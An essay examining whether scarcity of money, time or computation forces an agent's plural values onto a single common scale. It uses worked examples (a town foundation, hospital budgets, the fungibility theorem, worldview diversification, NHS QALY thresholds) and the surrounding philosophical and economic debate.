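# How Resource Limits Affect Whether an Agent's Values Share a Common Currency

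## The question and the terms it needs

People, organisations and some artificial systems pursue more than one thing for its own sake, such as health and knowledge, or liberty and equality. Philosophers have long argued over whether one scale can measure all such values, and economists and neuroscientists have their own versions of the dispute. Resource limits matter to this dispute because they make an agent give up some of one value to get more of another, and an agent that does this seems to treat a certain amount of one as worth a certain amount of the other. Many writers conclude that scarcity pushes an agent towards a common currency, a single scale on which it scores everything it values.

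A hypothetical small foundation funds a clinic and a library because its trustees care about the health and learning of their town's residents. Each $1,000 pays for ten patients at the clinic, up to the 600 who need treatment, or for twenty opening hours at the library, up to the 800 that readers would use. With $120,000, the trustees fund both in full and have $20,000 left over. Their spending doesn't reveal how they value treating a patient relative to opening the library for an hour, and they need not have a view. With only $80,000, they can treat all 600 patients and open the library for 400 hours, open it for 800 hours and treat 400 patients, or choose a mix in between. For each extra patient they treat, they must open the library for two fewer hours.

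The economist Lionel Robbins based his definition of economics on scarcity. In the *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) argued that someone who wants two things, and has ample time and means for both, has nothing to economise. Someone who wants bread and sleep, but lacks the time for all of both, must leave part of one want unmet. The first edition required that such a choice involve several ends, limited means, and means that can serve either end. In the second edition, of 1935, Robbins added that the ends must differ in importance, since otherwise the agent would be stuck like the ass in the fable between two equally attractive bundles of hay. He had earlier left this condition out as an unnecessary refinement, but it matters because it means he assumed a ranking of ends alongside scarcity and did not derive it from scarcity. A ranking also provides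 much less information than a scale with units, because it doesn't show how much more important one end is than another.

### Units and rankings

Value pluralism is the view that there are several distinct values, which do not reduce to one another or to a "supervalue" behind them all. Monists hold that there is only one value. A hedonist, for instance, thinks friendship and knowledge matter only so far as they bring pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), almost everyone accepts that many different things are good at the level of everyday choice, and the dispute is over whether one value underlies them. The trustees are pluralists in the deeper sense if health and learning are separate basic values for them, rather than two sources of a single value such as well-being.

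Two values are incommensurable when no common scale of units measures both. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) specifies that the scale is cardinal, meaning that it measures the size of differences, as a thermometer or a yardstick does. If health and learning are incommensurable, no statement of the form "treating this patient is worth 2.4 hours of reading" is true. The claim that values are incommensurable has a weak version, that no single unit measures every value, and a strong version, that no two values share a unit.

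Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Chang insists that options are always incomparable in some particular respect. Two careers may be incomparable as to well-being even though one offers more financial security. In the stock example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They do not seem equal either, because if they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Philosophers dispute what such cases prove. They also use the terms differently. Raz calls the options themselves "incommensurable", while Chang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) use the word only for the lack of a common unit.

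Geometry shows why the two terms need separating. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, as anyone can see, yet no unit fits a whole number of times into both. The ancient Greeks, who did not recognise irrational numbers, could rank the two lengths but could not state the difference exactly. (Real numbers now measure both, so, as Chang points out, the original example of incommensurability had a common scale after all.)

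Some cases involving values seem to lack that way out. Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017) compares a society that has basic liberties and sufficient economic welfare with a richer one that lacks the liberties. If basic liberties matter more than extra welfare above a sufficient level, the first society ranks higher, and nobody has to say how many units of welfare free speech is worth. Options can also be ranked when neither value is more important, provided the difference on one side is trivial. Much more liberty, for example, outweighs very slightly more equality. So options can often be ranked even when the values involved have no common unit. If no ranking holds between two options, however, they cannot both have places on one cardinal scale, because the scale would rank them. Trustees who confidently fund the clinic have shown that they can rank two grants, but they may have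 no common unit for health and learning.

### Trade-offs and scores

An agent can make some choices without an exchange rate, which is how much of one value it would give up for one more unit of another. Suppose the trustees have $80,000, treat 400 patients, open the library for 600 hours and leave $10,000 idle. Spending the idle money on the library adds 200 hours without taking anything from the clinic. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that gives more of at least one value and less of none. The trade-off frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible, so moving along it to get more of one value always means getting less of the other. The foundation's frontier runs from 600 patients and 400 hours to 400 patients and 800 hours.

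Even a Pareto improvement may not make things better overall. Chang has argued that the balance among values can matter in its own right, so adding pleasure to a life while changing nothing else might not make that life better. If Chang is right, "improvement" in this term refers only to the amounts of the separate values, not to the worth of the whole.

Choosing a point on the frontier takes something more, such as a score. Behaviour is scalarized if it maximizes a single numerical score that combines all the values, and linearly scalarized if that score is a weighted sum. If each patient counts for three points and each library hour for one, 600 patients and 400 hours score 2,200, while 400 patients and 800 hours score 2,000, so the clinic gets full funding. Multiplying the two amounts instead reverses the order, with scores of 240,000 and 320,000. Both scoring methods pick a point on the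 frontier, and the size of the budget gives the trustees no reason to use one method rather than the other.

### Three meanings of "the values become commensurable"

The claim that scarcity makes an agent's values commensurable could mean that an observer can describe the agent's behaviour with one scale. It could also mean that the agent computes with one scale and chooses by the result, or that the values themselves have a common measure, so that a patient is worth some number of library hours whatever anyone computes.

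Evidence for the claim about description does not establish the other two. Suppose the trustees have never scored anything and follow a rule of paying for every patient first, then spending what remains on the library. With $80,000 they treat 600 patients and fund 400 library hours, which is also the split that maximises the three-to-one score, and the match holds at every budget. An observer could therefore predict all their grants with a score they have never used. If treatment became twice as expensive, the match would fail, because a dollar spent on the library would then add more to the score than a dollar spent on the clinic, but the trustees would still pay for patients first. The observer could restore the match by raising the weight on patients.

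Decision theory has the same gap. Its representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences over uncertain prospects obey certain axioms, then a utility function and a probability function together reproduce those preferences. Easwaran writes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that, on the standard interpretation, preference is the fundamental notion, and the utilities and probabilities "are not themselves fundamentally real". Zynda argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that, unless one simply assumes the expected utility framework, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. An agent whose preferences fit a probability function therefore need not have one in its head. The same argument applies to a scale of value.

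Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains compute a common currency. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) argues that people give each option a single number for its expected value, whether it offers food, money, safety or leisure, and choose the highest. It draws on behavioural experiments, measurements of timing and computational models, among other methods. But choices alone cannot settle the question. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) makes this point about behaviour, and *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) extends it to brain recordings. A person might find the attribute on which the options vary most and choose by that attribute alone. This rule can mimic the predictions of a standard utility model, so brain activity can track "subjective value" in someone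 who never compares the options on one scale. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* (2021) describes several brain systems that compete to select the action, with weights that shift from moment to moment, so that the animal sometimes looks as if it were maximizing one utility. These alternatives do not refute the common-currency view, but they mean it needs evidence about how people and animals choose, not only a good fit to their choices.

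An agent may compute with one scale even if its values have no common measure. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, yet he hinted, as Chang reports, that a stipulated unit of currency might serve well enough for practical purposes. The trustees could adopt a points system because their auditor wants one, then change the weights next year without learning anything new about health. Values could also share a measure that the agent never consults. Moral philosophers distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to decide, and a theory with only one fundamental value may imply that people should think in terms of several if they do better that way.

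The claim about true measure also has a wide and a narrow form, which Henry Richardson distinguishes. In the wide form, which a common currency requires, the same value ranks the options in every conflict. In the narrow form, each conflict has some value that ranks its options, but that value may differ from one conflict to the next.

### Which limits, and when they bind

A limit binds when it changes what the agent does, so that relaxing it would let the agent achieve more. The foundation's budget binds below $100,000 but not above it. Economists call the gain from one more unit of a resource its shadow price, which for the foundation's budget is zero above $100,000. Robbins gives the air we breathe as an example of a resource whose limit does not bind, because losing a cubic foot of it ordinarily leaves nobody worse off.

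A binding limit on a resource sets one value against another only if the resource has rival uses, and Robbins counts the same use at a later time as a rival use. His example is the manna that fell from heaven. It may have been scarce, but if people could neither exchange it nor put off using it, they had nothing to economise.

Limits on money and on time to act both shrink the set of outcomes an agent can reach. The main difference is that money can be saved for later, unlike time. A limit on thinking time or computing power can leave every outcome within reach but stop the agent from finding the best one, or from comparing the ones it has found. Working out an exchange rate between values also takes thought, so this kind of limit might push an agent away from a common scale and towards simple rules like "clinic first". Developers usually fix another limit, a trained AI model's capacity (roughly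 its number of adjustable parameters), before the model makes any particular choice. If the parameters cannot serve two goals fully, training that improves performance on one may worsen it on the other. The formula that guides the training may then contain a common scale that corresponds to nothing in the model.

### Conflicts that no budget removes

Some values conflict only because resources are short. Boot describes 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 in a serious form and 500 in a milder one, and a budget that covers 500 treatments. Patients with the serious form need treatment more but would gain only one quality-adjusted life year each (a year of life weighted by the person's health during it), while those with the milder form would gain two. The doctors must therefore choose between treating the patients in greatest need and producing the most benefit. If the budget doubled,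 they could treat everyone and would no longer have to choose.

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued that some values conflict no matter how much money or time is available. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in March 1988, he said that spontaneity is incompatible with a capacity for organized planning, and rigorous justice with mercy, and that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". He considered it a conceptual truth that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together". If someone promised a perfect world in which these values no longer conflicted, he would reply that the promise used the old names for different values. Ronald Dworkin, however, doubted that values conflict in this inherent way once people understand them properly.

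Incompatible values need not be incommensurable, although Berlin's use of the words has caused confusion. Chang thinks that by "incommensurable" he meant that achieving one value means sacrificing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* credits him with a further claim, that no "common currency" fixes the relative importance of two values in the abstract. Either claim could be true without the other. The pleasure of a surprise and the pleasure of looking forward to it exclude each other, even if a single scale of pleasure measures both. The trustees with $120,000 serve both health and learning, whether or not the two have a common unit.

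Berlin thought people could still choose when values collide in this way. He recommended compromise, "so much liberty and so much equality", with priorities that are never final. This casts some doubt on the idea that scarcity creates a common currency. If having to give up one value for another were enough to produce a single scale, an agent whose values inherently conflict would already have one even with ample resources, and cutting its budget would only give it more occasions to use it. Scarcity can create the common currency only in conflicts like the foundation's, which a larger budget would remove.

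## How a shared budget sets an exchange rate between values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that when values conflict only because money is limited, scarcity calls for consistent prices. His example is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. Robert comes from a psychology experiment in which most people were angry at him for even weighing a child's life against other spending. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. A liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, costs $1 million and saves one. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and is expected to save 100.

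Yudkowsky supposes that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves, counts every life equally and gives money no value of its own. If Robert pays for Johnny's transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he saves one person. Buying the machine instead would save three and leave $900,000 left over. Once no such swap remains, some price per life separates what he funded from what he refused. If that price were $500,000, everything he bought would cost less than that per life saved, and everything he turned down would cost more. The price reflects what each dollar could have done elsewhere in the hospital.

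Yudkowsky points out that Robert need not have this price in his head. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. He may think it taboo to put a number on a life, and keep rearranging the budget until he can't find a way to save more people. So the argument supports only a claim about how an observer can describe Robert.

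Large, indivisible options are a bigger problem. A $200 million programme that would save 100,000 lives costs only $2,000 a life, but Robert can't afford it. Or he may have $4 million left when the remaining options are to save 15 lives for $5 million or eight for $4 million. He takes the second option, even though it costs more per life. Yudkowsky thinks a weaker form of the conclusion still holds in such cases, because Robert still buys the best options he can afford.

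The argument that a shared budget sets a single exchange rate seems too strong. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three possible projects, one that saves seven lives for $6 million and two that each save five lives for $5 million. The first costs less per life, but the other two together save ten lives and use the whole budget. To save the most lives, he has to reject the project with the lowest cost per life. No single price per life explains that choice, because any price high enough to justify the other two would also justify the first. The argument holds exactly only when Robert can fund any fraction of a project, and approximately when every project is small compared with the budget.

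### The shadow price

At Robert's price of $500,000 a life, another $1 million would save two more lives at the margin. This rate of lives saved per extra dollar is the shadow price of his budget. Because he values only lives, it relates a resource to a value and does not yet relate two values to each other.

For two values, suppose an agent has a budget B. It spends x on the first value and y on the second, which yields amounts v₁(x) and v₂(y), and it scores the result with weights w₁ and w₂. Its problem is to

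maximize w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(y), with x + y no greater than B.

Write v₁′(x) for the extra amount of the first value that the next small unit of money brings, and v₂′(y) likewise for the second. Assume that both shrink as spending grows. Moving a unit of money from the second value to the first changes the score by w₁v₁′(x) − w₂v₂′(y). If that difference is positive, the agent should move the money, and if it is negative, the agent should move money the other way. At the best split (provided both values get something) the difference is zero, so

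w₁v₁′(x) = w₂v₂′(y) = λ.

The number λ is the shadow price of the budget, because one more small unit of money adds λ to the score whichever value receives it. The same equation gives the exchange rate between the two values. To gain one more unit of the first value, the agent must give up v₂′(y)/v₁′(x) units of the second, which equals w₁/w₂ at the best split.

Suppose v₁ = 12x − x² and v₂ = 8y − y², where x and y are the amounts spent on each value. The first value peaks at 36 when x is 6, and the second peaks at 16 when y is 4. Spending more than that on either value reduces it.

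| Budget | Weights | Spending (x, y) | Amounts (v₁, v₂) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | any positive weights | (6, 4) | (36, 16) | 0 |
| 6 | equal (both 1) | (4, 2) | (32, 12) | 4 |
| 6 | w₁ doubled | about (4.67, 1.33) | about (34.2, 8.9) | about 5.33 |

The weights affect the agent's choice only when the budget is binding. With ten units of money or more, the agent reaches both peaks whatever its weights, and extra money is worthless to it. With six units and equal weights, it divides the money so that 12 − 2x = 8 − 2y, which together with x + y = 6 gives x = 4 and y = 2. Doubling the first weight moves two-thirds of a unit of money to the first value. The agent will now give up two units of the second value for one more of the first, where before it would give up only one. The two positive values of λ come from different scoring rules, so comparing them means little.

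With equal weights, λ equals 10 − B for any budget B between 2 and 10, so it falls steadily to zero as the budget grows. Below 2, the agent spends everything on the first value, because each unit of money does more for that value than it would for the second. Its spending then shows only a bound on the exchange rate. The clinic-and-library foundation is in the same position when it has $80,000 and treats all 600 patients first. An observer can infer only that the trustees value treating a patient at least as much as two library hours.

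The derivation took the weights as given, and the budget did not supply them. An observer can also work backwards from the agent's split to the weights. If the agent with six units splits them (3, 3), the first weight must be a third of the second, and if it splits them (5, 1), the first weight must be three times the second. Every split that gives the first value between two and six units fits some pair of weights, and the implied exchange rates run from zero upwards without limit. Even a split chosen at random in this range would imply a rate. Avoiding waste rules out only the splits that spend more than four units on the second value, where the extra money does harm. Finding a rate that fits a single split between two values is therefore no evidence that the agent had that rate before it divided the budget.

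### When avoiding waste limits the rate

Avoiding waste constrains the agent more when the same two values trade off in several places. Suppose a hospital has two departments with £100,000 each. Department 1 can save either two young patients or eight old ones, and department 2 can save either two young patients or two old ones, so the hospital has four possible plans.

| Department 1 | Department 2 | Lives saved | Worth of one young life, in old lives |
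|---|---|---|---|
| young | young | 4 young | 4 or more |
| old | young | 2 young, 8 old | between 1 and 4 |
| old | old | 10 old | 1 or less |
| young | old | 2 young, 2 old | no rate fits |

Under the last plan, department 1 acts as if a young life were worth at least four old ones, while department 2 acts as if it were worth no more than one. Swapping the two decisions saves six more old people and no fewer young ones. Neither decision looks wasteful from inside its own department, so someone has to compare the two to notice the loss.

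Avoiding waste rules out one of the four plans in this example. The hospital can still treat a young life as worth ten old lives, or half an old life, as long as both departments use the same rate. With a hundred departments, each facing a different trade-off, the range of rates consistent with all their choices would usually be much narrower, because each choice puts a limit on the rate.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with fruit. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and finally another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange she bought but got only two and three apples for the oranges she sold, so no fixed exchange rate fits her trades. As long as she prefers more apples to fewer, she is worse off whatever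 apples are worth relative to oranges.

With more kinds of fruit, the rates must also be consistent with one another. If an orange is worth two apples and a plum is worth half an apple, an orange must be worth four plums. Yudkowsky notes that once all the rates agree, one may as well introduce an abstract unit, the "utilon", and say that an apple is worth one, an orange two and a plum half. Setting the apple at 100 and rescaling the others would describe the same trades. The utilon is a common currency only in a very weak sense, because it is a unit of bookkeeping that adds nothing to the rates between the fruits. Yudkowsky denies having shown that utility is a separate thing that people should pursue instead of what they already want.

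### The weighted-sum theorem

*A fungibility theorem*, which credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, covers any number of values. The theorem concerns a set of policies, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation, and several functions v₁ to vₙ, each of which gives the amount of one value that a policy yields. The set must be convex in the following sense. For any two policies p and q, and any fraction t between 0 and 1, there is a third policy that yields t·vᵢ(p) + (1 − t)·vᵢ(q) of every value i. The conclusion is that any policy which leaves no room for a Pareto improvement maximizes some weighted sum c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, with constant weights, none of them negative. (At least one must be above zero, or the claim would be empty.)

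A graph with two values illustrates the proof. Each policy is a point, with the amount of the first value on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. Because of the convexity condition, the points form a region with no dents or holes. Let a be the point for a policy that allows no Pareto improvement. The points with more of both values than a fill the quadrant above and to the right of it. None of them is in the region, because it would be a Pareto improvement on a. A straight line can separate any two convex regions that do not overlap. (With more than two values, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane.) Here the line has to pass through a. It can't slope upwards, because it would cut into the quadrant, so it has the form c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ = constant, where neither weight is negative. Every available policy lies on or below the line, so none has a higher weighted sum than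 a.

In the worked example with six units of money and equal weights, the line v₁ + v₂ = 44 touches the region at (32, 12). Its slope gives the exchange rate, which here is one unit of v₁ for one unit of v₂. A smooth point on the frontier has only one such line, but a corner has many with different slopes, which is why each acceptable hospital plan fitted a range of rates.

Lotteries usually provide the convexity the theorem requires. If the hospital tosses a fair coin between the plan that saves four young patients and the plan that saves two young and eight old, it saves three young and four old on average. The theorem then applies to expected amounts. It may fail if the agent refuses to use lotteries and its frontier curves inward.

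The theorem also assumes that each value already has its own numerical scale, on which averages make sense. *A fungibility theorem* describes someone who lists what they care about, such as their own welfare, their family's, the survival of civilization and the welfare of all mammals, and who can score every possible history of the world on each item. This person can commit today to a policy for the rest of their life and has unlimited computation. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who can rank lives by how much friendship they contain but can't say that one difference is twice as large as another, because averaging requires such comparisons.

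*A fungibility theorem* presents its result as practical advice for a person who meets these conditions but maximizes no weighted sum. By maximizing some weighted sum, that person could get more of one thing they value without getting less of any other. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which they should trade one value for the other. For example, they should value an hour of their time at a specific number of dollars.

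Wei Dai objected in the comments that a procedure can always pick a point on the frontier and still need different weights when the available options change. He also asked why two people who can choose a point on their joint frontier with a bargaining rule would not simply use that rule. They could read the weights off the slope at the chosen point and program an AI to maximize the weighted sum, but the AI would only recompute the choice they had already made. A defender of the theorem answered that someone with a probability for each set of options they might face could choose one policy for all of them in advance, and that this policy would fit fixed weights. But those weights depend on the probabilities, and commenters pointed out that a policy that looks best under someone's current beliefs may not have looked best under their earlier ones. It is not obvious which beliefs should determine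 the weights.

Dai's objection seems right about what an agent has to compute. The proof starts with a given policy and finds weights that match it, so the agent need not have used those weights to choose the policy.

### What separate budgets do

Charitable foundations often give each of their causes its own budget. Nuño Sempere criticizes a simple form of this practice in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Worldview diversification means dividing money among several worldviews, or sets of beliefs and values, and spending each share by that worldview's standards. One worldview might give great weight to animals, and another to the distant future. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, adopted a version of this approach, but Sempere considers a cruder one in which each cause gets a fixed sum every year.

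He measures the good that two causes do in invented units called greens and reds. In the first year, the foundation buys 10 greens with money that could have bought 2 reds, and it buys 3 reds with money that could have bought 5 greens. If these choices reflect its values, one green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds. The next year, the green projects are weaker and the red ones are stronger, but the budget for each cause stays the same. The foundation therefore funds green grants it would have rejected a year earlier and rejects red grants it would have funded.

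Suppose that in the second year the foundation buys 2 greens with money that could have bought 4 reds. That choice implies that a green is worth at least 2 reds, which the first year's range ruled out. Suppose also that the 2 greens cost as much as the 3 reds did in the first year. If the foundation had moved that sum from red to green in the first year, it would have lost 3 reds and gained 5 greens. If it had then moved the same sum from green to red in the second year, it would have lost 2 greens and gained 4 reds. Over the two years it would have gained 3 greens and 1 red for the same total spending, so the fixed sums left it with less of both than it could have had.

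A reply in the discussion of *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* argues that a foundation with one worldview and a constant yearly budget has the same problem, so keeping worldviews apart isn't the cause. Such a foundation can solve it by borrowing from future budgets or saving for them. In the example above, borrowing from the green budget's second year gives up 2 greens then and gains 5 now, while saving from the red budget gives up 3 reds now and gains 4 later. The total gain is the same 3 greens and 1 red, without anyone comparing greens with reds. If the foundation kept shifting money within each budget until a dollar did equally well in both years, the implied exchange rates in the two years would also match, although nobody had set one. Consistent rates are therefore weak evidence that anyone at the foundation weighed the causes against each other.

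The other remedy is trade between worldviews. Sempere describes the foundation as a moral parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, and the delegates could swap funding between causes or agree on a fixed exchange rate in advance. He says a bargained rate would be "dangling" because it would depend on who negotiated well or was more stubborn. He suspects a funder would do better to ask directly how much it values results in each cause.

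One answer to Sempere is that bargained rates are no more arbitrary than the alternative. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves its preferences unchanged, so those preferences do not show how its units of utility compare with another agent's. That is why groups of people usually vote instead of adding up their utilities. This answer works well for delegates who represent different people, but it is less convincing for Open Philanthropy, which, as Sempere notes, had a single funder. He found it hard to believe that one man would want to forgo Pareto improvements.

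Sempere also imagines a world in which only one koala survives. A foundation with a fixed animal budget would spend all of it on that koala, even if the same money could do far more for people. Another commenter replied that this is an objection to budgets for causes, but not to budgets for worldviews. A worldview that values animals also values humans and includes a judgment about how much each matters, so its budget would fund the koala only up to some price. This defence of worldview budgets is also a partial concession, because each budget now contains an exchange rate between animals and humans.

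Trade also depends on trust. In the discussion, a defender of separate budgets imagines that the delegate who worries about AI becomes more alarmed each year and keeps borrowing from the delegate who worries about factory farming, promising to repay when the alarm subsides, which may never happen. Separate budgets exist partly so that one worldview can protect its money in case another turns out to be badly wrong, and they can't do this if delegates can draw on each other's budgets whenever they plead urgency. Open Philanthropy also argued that people with different fundamental values would probably agree to some such division if they did not know which of them would end up with the money. Its policy did allow some exceptions. Under a principle that Sempere quotes, it would accept a modest, ordinary loss by one worldview's standards for a huge and unusual gain by another's. This limits how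 far the implied exchange rates can diverge, but it doesn't set a specific rate.

Sempere concedes that nobody can yet find most of the Pareto improvements he has in mind. He says researchers can estimate the value of grants fairly well in global health, have only begun to in animal welfare, and barely can for speculative work on the long-term future. He still thinks better estimates would be worth their cost, perhaps under $10 million for a foundation with tens of billions. That may be optimistic. With estimates this poor, a trade that looks like a gain for both causes could easily be a loss for one of them, and a fixed split is a reasonable way to avoid acting on bad numbers.

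### A health service with several prices

Some health services publish a price for health, usually per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Phelps and Madhavan (2018), in *Resource allocation in decision support frameworks*, describe a system that announces a limit of $100,000 per QALY but only has enough money to fund treatments up to $80,000 per QALY. A treatment at $90,000 per QALY is within the announced limit but doesn't get funded. They call the $80,000 the shadow price, "the price that really matters".

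In England the stated price also exceeds the shadow price, but the National Health Service (NHS) pays it for new medicines and has less to spend on other care. NICE, the body that judges whether new treatments are worth their cost, long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. On the government's instructions, it raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 in 2026, which it expects will let it approve three to five more medicines a year. Yet *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026), a June impact assessment from the Department of Health and Social Care, estimates that the NHS produces one more QALY for every extra £15,000, based on University of York research that put the figure at £12,981. A medicine that provides 100 QALYs at £30,000 each costs £3 million, and by the department's estimate that money would have provided 200 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS.

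The department uses a third figure, £70,000, for what society would pay for a QALY, based on people's willingness to pay to avoid a risk of death. Officials first convert a cost to the NHS into lost QALYs at £15,000 each, then convert those QALYs into pounds at £70,000 each, so that they can add effects on health to effects on business. For instance, a project that costs the NHS £15 million and provides 1,200 QALYs displaces 1,000 QALYs, so its net benefit is 200 QALYs, or £14 million.

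An organisation can calculate in a common currency without letting the result decide what it does. The assessment concerned a cut in the payments that some drug companies make to the NHS. It put the loss to patients at about 500 QALYs, worth £35 million, and the gain to British shareholders at £2 million. The department proposed the cut anyway, citing benefits it had not priced, such as a more stable system for pricing medicines.

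If the NHS cared only about health, a stated price above the shadow price would be wasteful, like Robert buying the transplant and refusing the dialysis machine. Several health economists take this view. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, point out that NICE's manual ties the limit to the health that other patients lose, but that NICE never based its figures on measurements of that loss. They cite an estimate that NHS spending on medicines between 2000 and 2020 caused patients to lose 1.25 million more QALYs than the medicines provided.

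Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, add that cheap care is underfunded. Help with giving up smoking costs at most £6,875 per QALY, and programmes to get inactive people moving cost between £495 and £2,754 per QALY. The trade deal behind the higher range also cuts drug companies' rebates and commits the country to spend more on new medicines, and they predict that it will cause about 229,000 extra deaths by 2036. They assume that the NHS gets no extra money to pay for the deal. They also apply estimates of the effects of small spending changes to a sum that reaches £8.8 billion a year, so the number of deaths is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

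The government responds that the NHS is buying more than health. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls the limit a matter of public policy about how much of the budget should go to innovative treatments. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, takes a similar view in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, arguing that the limit should also reflect aims such as attracting innovation and supporting growth. On this view, paying £30,000 for a QALY that costs £15,000 elsewhere implies that the innovation that comes with it is worth at least one more QALY.

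A second value can explain away any gap of this kind, just as some pair of weights fits any single split. The explanation would be more convincing if the government paid a similar rate for innovation in other areas. Adding a value also doesn't increase the budget. In the method Phelps and Madhavan propose, a system that gives health half the weight in its decisions should double its limit per QALY, for example from $80,000 to $160,000. More treatments then qualify for the same budget, so the system must find new funds, drop something it already pays for, or lower the limit again.

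Critics also dispute the shadow price. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, objects in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* that the York estimates varied widely between diseases, and that £15,000 would be £19,085 in current prices. Even the higher figure is below NICE's new range. The variation between diseases may matter more, because an organisation that wanted only QALYs would move money towards the diseases where it bought the most QALYs, until the differences disappeared. Some economists told The Pharmaceutical Journal, for its feature *NICE medicines thresholds*, that it was too early to judge the effect on patients.

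*Beyond the Margin* (2026) estimates that the NHS spends an average of £30,300 to £44,150 per QALY, mostly above NICE's new range. This average doesn't show what the next £15,000 would achieve, so it is not a shadow price. The paper suggests that the average is higher than the shadow price of £15,000 per QALY because parts of the service may be inefficient, or because the NHS spends heavily on the dignity and welfare of people whose health can't improve much. If the NHS does spend heavily on dignity, patients lose more than QALYs when a new medicine displaces that care, and £15,000 per QALY understates the loss.

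## Whether one exchange rate survives a change of budget

The weights that fit an agent's choice from one budget may not fit its choice from another, as Wei Dai objected in the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*. An agent whose weights change with its options isn't maximizing any fixed weighted sum. Only some of these agents have a common currency.

### One score with a changing rate

Suppose an agent splits a budget B between two values, spending x on the first and y on the second. It gets x units of the first value and √y units of the second, so each further unit of the second costs more than the last. The agent maximizes the product of the two amounts, x·√y. The best split always spends two-thirds of the budget on the first value. With a budget of 3, the agent gets 2 units of the first value and 1 of the second. With a budget of 12, it gets 8 and 2.

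If the agent has v₁ of the first value and v₂ of the second, a small gain in v₂ raises the product by v₁ times that gain, and a small loss of v₁ lowers it by v₂ times that loss. So at the margin, the agent will give up v₁/v₂ units of the first value for one more unit of the second. That rate is 2 when the budget is 3, and 4 when the budget is 12. The agent applies the same standard both times, but with the larger budget it has more of the first value relative to the second, so it will give up more of the first for each extra unit of the second.

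An observer who saw only the smaller budget might conclude that the second value has twice the weight of the first. An agent with those weights and a budget of 12 would spend 11 on the first value and 1 on the second, so all nine extra units of money would go to the first. The real agent spends 8 and 4. It has a common currency, because one score covers everything it values, but no constant exchange rate, so its behaviour is scalarized but not linearly scalarized.

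### Choosing the weights in advance

The theorem's defender replied to Dai that fixed weights apply to a policy chosen in advance for all possible budgets. Suppose budgets of 3 and 12 are equally likely. The table compares the agent that multiplies with one that always gives the second value three times the weight of the first.

| Budget | Multiplying: amounts | Multiplying: product | Fixed weights: amounts | Fixed weights: product |
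|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | about 1.1 |
| 12 | (8, 2) | 16 | (9.75, 1.5) | about 14.6 |
| Average | (5, 1.5) | 9 | (5.25, 1.5) | about 7.9 |

The fixed weights yield more of the first value on average and no less of the second. If the agent cares only about the average amount of each value, multiplying is wasteful for the same reason that using different rates in two hospital departments was. But if the agent cares about the product, the fixed weights are worse at both budgets. The reply to Dai therefore works only for agents that want as much as possible of each value on average, regardless of how the amounts are combined in particular outcomes.

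A commenter used food and water to illustrate the problem. Someone can have 1,000 units of one and none of the other, or 100 units of each. Any weighted sum of food and water favours 1,000 units of whichever has the greater weight, but the person then survives for about one day instead of about 100. Another participant answered that nobody wants to maximize expected food. A person with three units of water and no food would rather have three units of food than an even chance of seven or none. Food and water are means to survival, so the sum should count survival instead.

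That answer is convincing for food and water, but not in every case. Someone might want friendship and knowledge each for its own sake and still think that a life with plenty of one and none of the other goes badly. Such a person has no further goal, like survival, that could replace the two values in the sum.

Dai answered that weights chosen this way also depend on the probabilities. With even odds, a weight of 3 gives the agent the same average amount of the second value as multiplying did. If the larger budget had only a one-in-ten chance, the matching weight would be 2.2. The agent's exchange rate then depends on its forecast of its own budget as well as on its values. The defender proposed starting a step earlier, by assigning a probability to each set of beliefs the agent might adopt, so that it could keep the same weights while its beliefs changed, but the weights would still depend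 on those initial probabilities.

### Rules that fit no single score

Some agents judge each option by what else is available. Suppose an agent calculates what share of the best attainable amount of each value an option provides, then picks the option whose lower share is highest. If it is offered (10, 4) and (5, 7), the best attainable amounts are 10 and 7. The option (10, 4) provides all of the first and 57% of the second, while (5, 7) provides 50% of the first and all of the second. The agent picks (10, 4) because its lower share is 57%, compared with 50% for (5, 7).

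Adding the option (2, 14) doubles the best attainable amount of the second value to 14, so (10, 4) provides only 29% of it. The new option provides 20% of the best amount of the first value. The agent picks (5, 7), which provides half of the best amount of each value.

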